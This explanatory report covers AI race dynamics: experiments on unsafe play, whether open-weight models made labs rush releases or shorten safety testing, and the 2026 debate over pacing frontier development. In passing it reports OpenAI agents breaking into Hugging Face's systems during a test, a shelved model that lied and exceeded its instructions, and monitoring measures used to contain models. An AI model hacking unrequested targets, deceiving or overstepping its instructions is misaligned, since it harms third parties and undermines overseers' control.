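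The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83 and 87 percent. This is only a weak test of whether crowded races are more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs. A company's managers also have investors, colleagues and laws to think about, so none of these results is strong evidence of what a company would do.

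### A close rival and a cheap imitator

The human experiment tests how people respond to a rival who is nearly level with them and got there by the same kind of effort. An open-weight developer can instead repeat what the leader did at a fraction of the cost. The players also had no investors who might withdraw their money, and the winner took the whole prize, while real followers can earn something by selling a similar product.

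A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk. Real accidents can hurt other people, which might make some players more careful and others less so. The game also protects the loser from setbacks, so a player can sometimes earn more points by losing on purpose. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who are always unsafe expect about 7 points each in an average race. Someone who plays safe once and then copies an unsafe rival's moves stays half a step behind, avoids any setback and collects about 17 points. In a real race, a company in second place can still cause a disaster.

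Every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to unsafe play. Measuring that would require comparing them with people who develop the technology alone or face a weaker rival.

An experiment on replication pressure would need a follower who receives the leader's progress after a set delay. Researchers could assign the roles and the delay at random. They would also have to change the prize, because a follower who only receives old progress can never overtake the leader. The leader could instead earn money each round based on its lead, much as a company earns more while its model is clearly better than the free ones.

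Suppose customers pay the leader only while it is at least three steps ahead, and the follower advances only by copying. After the first few rounds, the lead equals the leader's speed multiplied by the copying delay.

| Copying delay | Lead with safe development | Lead with unsafe development | What keeps the customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds | 4 steps | 6 steps | Either kind |
| 2 rounds | 2 steps | 3 steps | Only unsafe development |
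| 1 round | 1 step | 1.5 steps | Neither kind |

Here a leader needs to hurry only when the delay is two rounds, because with a longer delay it has time to develop safely, and with a shorter one hurrying doesn't help. If income rose smoothly with the lead instead, a shorter delay would always weaken the reason to hurry, because unsafe development would add less to the lead. Real people might not follow either calculation. In the existing experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent should have had a large effect but made no visible difference.

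The experiment would also need a comparison group in which the rival stays equally close through its own work. If leaders played unsafe equally often in both groups, they would be reacting to the small gap rather than to the copying.

### Experiments that did allow copying

No published experiment appears to have used this treatment. The closest test of a copying delay is a contest described in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015). Over two weeks, 733 programmers, mathematicians and scientists tried to write the best program for a problem in computational biology, with rewards based on rank. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups whose members could see and reuse each other's attempts either immediately or only after the two weeks were over.

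More people took part, and they worked harder, when nobody could copy during the contest, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary. Immediate copying led to better programs at lower cost, but people explored fewer approaches. The lower participation and effort under immediate copying support the old argument that easy copying makes people invest less. The experiment doesn't show whether easy copying would also make people more careful, since participants chose how much to work and had no safety measures to skip. Boudreau and Lakhani had few separate groups to compare, because each had to be large, and they didn't test any delay between zero and the full length of the contest.

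Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, studied a race in which rivals learn from each other immediately. In a Montreal laboratory, 94 people played 470 two-player races, each won by the first player to collect 16 points of knowledge and so win a patent. Players bought zero, one or two points in each round, and if both invested, each received an extra point from the other's work.

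People invested most when they were level, less when they led and least when they were behind. The size of the gap mattered too:

| Gap in knowledge | Leaders choosing the highest investment | Followers choosing the highest investment | Followers investing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| 3 points | 44% | 47% | 33% |
| 4 points | 51% | 31% | 53% |

Leaders invested most when the follower was close, which is consistent with the concern that a short lag makes companies hurry. But the gaps depended partly on players' earlier choices, so people who tend to invest heavily may be more common at some gaps than at others. People also invested more after a round in which they had gained from a rival's work. This is weak evidence that copying spurs effort, because they could gain only if both players had just invested, and pairs that were already investing may have kept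 doing so.

Followers often gave up in this experiment because catching up cost money and the loser got nothing back. In the AI race experiment, an unsafe move cost nothing at the time and paid more, so a player who was behind had little reason to stop trying. An open-weight developer's situation is between these two, because copying makes catching up cheaper but the developer still has to pay for chips and staff.

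## Have companies changed their speed or safety work because of open models?

Open models were part of the reason OpenAI published the weights of some of its own models, but there is little evidence that they have led any leading company to release its best models sooner or test them less. The strongest evidence is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward after DeepSeek published R1, but nobody has shown which releases moved. People who describe rushed testing mostly blame competition from companies with closed models. In the summer of 2026, when strong open models were appearing about once a month, Google and OpenAI both held models back.

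### What would count as evidence

Suppose OpenAI cut its testing of a new model from four weeks to one. Before blaming open models, an outsider would want to know whether the cut followed an open release, or whether OpenAI expected one soon. It would help if the people who made the decision gave open models as their reason. The outsider would also have to check whether OpenAI shortens testing just as much when a closed rival launches a strong model.

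Timing alone is weak evidence that a company was responding to an open model, because open releases are now so frequent. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 a month later, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Nearly every day between mid-June and mid-September was within a month after one of these releases, so almost any decision OpenAI or Google made that summer could look like a response.

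Stated reasons are more useful, but an executive talking to nervous investors wants the company to seem fast, and employees who dislike a deadline may not know why their managers set it.

Delays are also easier to spot than rushed releases. Everyone can see when Google misses a date it has announced, but if a company moves a launch from April to March without having announced either date, only its staff will know. So the public record probably makes these companies look more patient than they are.

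### OpenAI's promise after R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, on the evening of Nvidia's share crash, Altman called R1 "impressive", welcomed the new competitor and added "we will pull up some releases", The Hill reported. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* took this to mean that OpenAI would bring forward part of its schedule. The timing is consistent with R1 having prompted the change, and Altman himself gave it as the reason.

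It is harder to find a release that OpenAI brought forward. The company launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, Deep Research on 2 February and GPT-4.5 on 27 February. But o3-mini was on time, because OpenAI had said when it unveiled the o3 models in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that Altman was referring to o3, but the full version did not appear until April. OpenAI had published no dates for Deep Research or GPT-4.5, so Altman may have brought one of those forward as promised, but nobody outside the company can check.

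The rest of the post suggests a small change at most. Altman wrote that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue its research plan and that computing power mattered more than ever.

Altman conceded that OpenAI's lead had shrunk. According to the technology journalist Pastor, he said this in a Reddit question-and-answer session celebrating the launch of o3-mini. His concession supports the idea that R1 put pressure on OpenAI, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did less testing.

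A closed model might have provoked the same response, because DeepSeek's low price would have been a threat even if the company had kept its weights secret. Altman also did not seem especially troubled by copying. He said of distillation, "Whatever, that's fine," although OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, described the change. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was most of the time between the end of its training and its release.

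Journalists who retold the story blamed different competitors. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) blames open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, while City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. Meta was also publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time. The people City AM quotes do not blame any particular rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said only that the companies were "all in a rush".

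The decline probably began before R1. In 2024, OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week before the launch that May. That was eight months before R1, and open developers were just catching up with GPT-4. R1 may have shortened testing further, but OpenAI was already rushing for other reasons.

OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tests and testing models that were nearly finished. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI updated its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. It added that experts would still carry out slower "deep dives".

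This explanation has some merit. Suppose a company tests one new model for 24 weeks, then releases eight updates to it the next year and tests each for a week. Testing time per release has fallen by 96 percent, but total testing time has fallen by only two thirds. If the updates change little, total testing time is a better measure of how much the company has cut its safety work.

But the explanation does not account for a claim by some of OpenAI's own researchers, reported by City AM, that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. If true, that would be a real reduction in effort. Testing a nearly finished model can also miss the effects of the last round of training.

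Similar complaints returned in summer 2026. Around July, five developers released or previewed major models. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions new models from OpenAI and Meta. Thinking Machines, Moonshot and Alibaba followed in the middle of the month. Some testers told Axios that they now had days to study a model before release, when they used to have weeks.

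Axios attributes this to American frontier companies racing to get models to market, and does not mention open models as a cause. K3 in particular can't explain much of it. Before K3's release, companies were already giving testers only a few days, and they were not doing so in anticipation of K3, which arrived months earlier than people had expected.

Some of the evaluators' problems would exist even without a race. Companies often give several testers one shared connection to a model, and the testers quickly reach its usage limit. Tests have also become expensive. One evaluation company wanted to check whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws, but information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, attributes these problems to evaluators getting access only when companies volunteer it, which means they have to stay on good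 terms with the companies and can't insist on more time.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its own rules. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It promises to do four things in that case:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
- announce publicly that it is making an adjustment
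- check that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and quoted Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

The clause applies to any frontier developer, but open-weight models are the most likely to trigger it. A closed developer can copy OpenAI's safeguards, but an open-weight developer can't stop people from removing them. It is now harder for OpenAI to argue that no open-weight model is dangerous enough for the clause to apply, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose refusals are easy to bypass, has matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests.

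A short lag also makes the third condition easier to meet. If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good at hacking as OpenAI's, OpenAI can argue that weaker safeguards on its own model add little to the overall risk. Open models could therefore reduce a company's safety effort even if it had lost no customers to them.

However, the clause only gives permission, and OpenAI would have to announce any use of it. In August 2026, less than two weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenAI instead imposed stricter requirements on its next model. It also said it would revise the framework, so the clause may change.

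Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

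This is the clearest case of a leading company weakening a safety commitment because of what other developers might do, but the company's reasoning applies whether or not those developers publish weights. Open models were several months behind in early 2026, so if Anthropic had paused, OpenAI or Google would probably have overtaken it well before any open-weight developer did.

### Models that came late

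If open models mainly made companies hurry, companies should have moved quickly in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main open-weight releases alongside what OpenAI and Google did.

| Date in 2026 | Open-weight releases | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 July | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 | Bloomberg reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is months late |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights | |
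| 7 August | | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model |
| 18 August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some training |
| September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 28 September | | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-October | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open | |
| 23 October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| 18 November | | OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases |

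In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. That month, the company postponed it to July to collect more comments from early testers, according to a Business Insider report relayed by IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). By mid-July, the model was months behind Google's internal plan, as PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) reported.

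The delay was mainly because Gemini was not good enough at programming. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google updated the training data in late June, with disappointing results. Ten current and former employees described frustration inside the company, where many feared losing ground to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google was also discussing the model's abilities and safety standards with the US government, but the employees did not cite this as the main reason for the delay.

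Google was under heavy pressure from competitors and still waited to release a model. This is evidence that competition does not always lead to early releases, because a company gains little by launching a model that is worse than its rivals'. The delay does not show that Google put safety first. The rivals that worried its staff also had closed models, not open ones.

The delay also makes the stock-market evidence about K3 harder to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell as much as 3.2 percent on the day of the Bloomberg story. That day is within the window in which Taboga measured a 6.5 percent drop around K3's launch, so part of the drop may have been unrelated to Moonshot.

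In October, Google DeepMind reported steady progress on its own index of capability. If open models had pushed the company to develop AI much faster, the index should have started rising more steeply. But the steady trend is weak evidence against such pressure, because a company already using all its chips may be unable to speed up, however worried it is. The index also doesn't measure whether Google spent less time testing its models before release.

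In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, during a safety test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards at that level during development as well as at release, so the company slowed its work on Astra and paused activities that did not meet the new security standards.

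OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that such models would behave as intended. Many other experiments had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes these changes as a shift of resources towards safety.

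OpenAI also began monitoring much more of what its models did during training and testing. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run, compared with about 1 percent for Anthropic's screening of customers' requests. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the company presumably accepted a lower profit.

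This was a large increase in safety effort at a time when open models were unusually close. K3 had been 95 days behind the frontier at its release, and a two-week pause is about 15 percent of that. OpenAI's stated reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability, though its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke of the urgency of preparing for similar development outside the company. A company that expects others to build dangerous models soon may therefore hurry its security work as well as its releases.

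But the pause shows only that a serious accident can outweigh competition for a while. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did reach the critical level and set out the safeguards for its release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale that month. Perhaps OpenAI would have waited longer without close rivals. It has since said that the pause hurt it competitively, and it argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

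**GPT-6.1 Astra.** Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to release this model in October, and that people expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in tests it was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

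Two months after K3 and about six weeks after GLM-5.3, OpenAI gave up the sales from a model it had built and planned to release, for safety reasons. This is the best counterexample to the fear that a short replication lag makes companies careless.

The decision was less expensive than it sounds, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it had new products to sell. Another model of the next generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, was on sale by the time Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October. Customers also have their own reasons to avoid an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions. We could learn more from the decision if OpenAI had shelved a model that customers liked and that was dangerous only to other people.

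OpenAI has continued to accept some delay. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. By then the company was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI had concluded from the July break-in that isolating a highly capable model from other systems was not enough to contain it.

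Government pressure caused some of the companies' caution in mid-2026. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government ordered it to cut off foreign users, and Meta came under pressure to submit its models for review. When the government made OpenAI limit a release, Altman complained in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Tech Brew. Late or restricted releases from those months are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave without government pressure.

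### Changing prices and access

A company can respond to an open model by cutting prices instead of changing its schedule. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in the quarter when K3 came out, but it is unclear whether K3 was the cause, since cheap closed models such as xAI's Grok 4.5 also gave OpenAI reason to lower its prices.

Leading developers have also made their models harder to copy, for example by hiding the models' step-by-step reasoning. This is a more specific response to followers than a price cut, but it may not be aimed only at open-model developers, since closed developers can distil models too. Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because of its hacking skills, not to prevent copying.

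### Publishing weights in response

OpenAI's decision to publish weights again is the best-supported case of an open model changing a leading company's behaviour. OpenAI had released no open-weight language model since 2019. One of its reasons was that Chinese companies would use its technology to improve their own models. Less than two weeks after R1's release, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025.

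The timing and Altman's explanation both suggest that DeepSeek's R1 influenced OpenAI's plan to publish weights, and a closed rival would have given OpenAI little reason to do so. But Rao, an AI specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the plan was not mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. Rao also thought OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill among open-source developers if it stayed out of open source, which is still pressure from open models.

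This response seems to have increased OpenAI's safety work. Altman postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The company also trained a deliberately dangerous copy of the model, which it would have had less reason to do for a model it kept on its own servers. But publishing the weights creates a risk that OpenAI could have avoided by keeping the model closed.

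Meta's case is less clear. In October 2026 it published Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranks the model above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A few days earlier, Meta had released a much stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use Muse Spark Open in their products, so Meta can ask the biggest hosting companies for a share of their earnings from it.

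Meta gave the open model extra safety training because people would run it without the protections of a hosted model. Some observers thought the training had damaged the model, since it scored lower than the newest closed version, Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thinks the open model was probably the older version 1.2 with the extra training. If so, the training lowered its score on the Intelligence Index by only about one point.

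Competition may have affected when Meta published the weights. The American start-up Reflection and the French company Mistral had both announced new models, and Meta published the weights of a stronger one before either published theirs. But Meta had already said it was preparing to open version 1.2, so it may simply have kept to its plan. It also had a commercial reason to publish. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first, so Meta could expect plenty of users for a model that was three months behind K3 and still not as good.

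## Does a short lag make slowing down pointless?

A short lag limits how long a leader can slow down alone, but it doesn't make slowing down pointless. If followers do all their own research, a leader that is four months ahead can take about four extra months before one of them overtakes it. The leader can take longer if followers depend on copying it, and longer still if they agree to slow down too.

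People who oppose a slowdown usually argue that followers would keep going at full speed, pass the leader and build the same dangerous systems with less care, so the leader would give up its position without making anyone safer. Whether this argument is right depends on how much followers rely on the leader, how much safety work can be done in a few months, and whether China would agree to slow down.

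### Amodei's proposal

The dispute intensified on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

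Under this proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
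3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Now, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard's summary of his essay in *The Race to What?* (2026). He expects those projects to run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If they did so and avoided disaster, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. Amodei therefore also asks the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling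 and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

The nearest rivals, however, are American. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety work. If so, OpenAI or Google would overtake a slower Anthropic well before Moonshot did. The second step of Amodei's plan is meant to prevent this. If the American companies slow down together, none of them loses its place to another, and they can use their joint lead over China for safety work.

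### The American response

Altman agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported both replies as support for a slowdown, but the only commitment in either was Altman's promise of access for evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

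*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the proposal as a gift to China and called it a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September. Grech wrote three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it since.

Other officials were milder but also put the race with China first. Qi (2026) relays Reuters reports on two of them in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead was important. In the press, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

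Johnson was objecting to a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Amodei also agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. They disagree over how much of the American lead the companies should give up for safety.

Some critics distrust Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Karpf thinks the industry should not be left to police itself. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further, describing the proposal as a moat and Anthropic's talk of extreme risk as marketing.

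A slowdown alone would do little to protect the leading companies from competition. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slow down and open-weight developers don't, customers get a close substitute sooner. The leaders would benefit if a slowdown froze the ranking among them or came with restrictions on followers, so the request about chips gives these critics a better case. But the idea had support well beyond Anthropic's management. Willison describes an open letter of 28 July, six weeks before the essay, in which 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it.

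### The White House Accord

The government chose audits instead of a speed limit. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, together with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
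- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of these terms limits how fast they may improve their models, so Huang could sign without changing his mind about slowing down. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves room for laws later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

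An audit that finds a serious flaw may delay an AI model, though in Gan's model of the race, audits could make it safer without slowing it. But the Accord does little about followers. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Amazon, which released the strongest American open-weight model two months later. Even a signatory such as Meta can hardly monitor a model in use once other people have downloaded the weights.

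### How much time does a lead buy?

A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on copying. It is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses three quantities:

- L is the leader's lead, in months.
- v is the leader's speed after it slows down, as a fraction of its old speed.
- c is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying the leader.

Suppose both advance at the same speed at first, so the lag is steady. When the leader slows down, the copied part of the follower's progress slows by the same proportion, while the follower's own research continues as before:

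follower's speed = (1 − c) + cv

The gap closes at the difference between the two speeds, (1 − c) + cv − v, which equals (1 − c)(1 − v). So:

time to catch up = L/((1 − c)(1 − v))

If a leader with a four-month lead slows to half speed, a follower working independently gains half a month every month and catches up in eight months. A follower that gets half of its progress from copying the leader needs 16 months, and one that gets all of its progress that way never catches up.

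A leader may care more about how long it can postpone a dangerous capability without letting the follower reach it first. Each month of postponement uses up 1 − c months of its lead L, so it can postpone the capability by at most L/(1 − c) months, whether it slows down a little for a long time or a lot for a short time.

| Share of follower's progress from copying | Time to catch up, leader at half speed | Time to catch up, leader at three-quarters speed | Longest postponement the leader can afford |
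|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| Half | 16 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| Three quarters | 32 months | 64 months | 16 months |
| All | Never | Never | No limit |

Amodei's extra year would therefore require followers to get two thirds of their progress from copying, and two years would require five sixths.

The formula overstates how well a leader that slows down would stay ahead, because it assumes that copying slows down at the same moment. A follower that is four months behind still has four months of the leader's older work to copy. If copying continued at full speed for those four months, the follower in the second row would catch up with a half-speed leader in 12 months instead of 16. A follower that only copied would still never catch up, but the gap in capability would shrink by half. If the leader stopped completely, any of these followers could catch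 up in four months.

This matters a great deal when the leader pauses completely. In the main example of Gan's more detailed model, the follower then needs 12 months to catch up, but the simple formula gives almost 32. So the formula fits a long, mild slowdown better than a sudden stop.

Nobody has measured how much of followers' progress comes from copying, whether through distillation or by learning what works, though *America First* mentions a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, made after Kimi K3's release. The essay cautiously concludes that pacing American companies would probably slow open models from the rest of the world as well. It adds that a company can slow its public releases without slowing its internal progress much. That would give followers less to copy and protect the lead, but it wouldn't address the danger that worries Amodei most, which can arise before release.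 OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### Months of lead or years of chips?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, argues that the American lead in computing power matters more than the few months between American and Chinese models. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Doubling the chips doesn't double the speed of research, so Parrack estimates that the American company can do research about 1.9 times as fast. If these estimates are right, it could match its Chinese rival's research with under a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

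Epoch AI's November estimate also suggests a large American advantage. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites are a poor guide to national totals, because a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites, but the biggest training runs are easier to do in one place.

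If American companies really do research 1.9 times as fast, copying could explain why the lag hasn't grown steadily since 2024. A follower whose own research runs at 1/1.9, or 53 percent, of the leader's speed would need to get the other 47 percent of its progress from the leader to stay a fixed distance behind. By the formula above, a four-month lead would then allow a postponement of about seven and a half months. This is a crude inference, since American companies also spend much of their computing power on serving customers, and Chinese developers may use theirs more efficiently.

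Parrack also argues that companies may lose less time by slowing down than people expect. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one company's problems over one summer, and a company that tested more to avoid such accidents would still spend time on the tests.

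If a rival stole the weights or the main research secrets, a lead of any length would immediately shrink to almost nothing. Parrack therefore considers better security one of the best uses of the time a slowdown would provide.

Even at equal capability, the side with more chips could run more copies of its models. Parrack calculates that if China spent half its computing power on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over:

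(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

If three American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would still be 15. Parrack thinks this would allow several AI defenders for every AI attacker. But an attacker only needs one weak system, and extra computing power doesn't ensure that hospitals install updates.

### Would China slow down too?

A lead of this size may be far too short if safety work takes years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an American law that would include audits, resident evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also maintained that the right choices could make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz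 (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Lifland concludes that the United States can't slow down for that long within its lead and probably needs a deal with China. Lifland thinks the country should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate. American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Lifland therefore sees the short lag as a reason to seek an agreement, whereas Johnson sees it as a reason not to stop.

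The public response from China has been discouraging. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gao wanted regulation to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. The experts who rejected a slowdown also supported safety measures and global cooperation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*), which leaves room for agreement on safety rules. These experts advise the government but don't speak for it.

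Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, had given a different reason in September. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports his view that Chinese laboratories can't yet see the risks that American ones describe and should build faster. A developer well behind the frontier may see fewer alarming incidents, but this excuse has weakened since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests.

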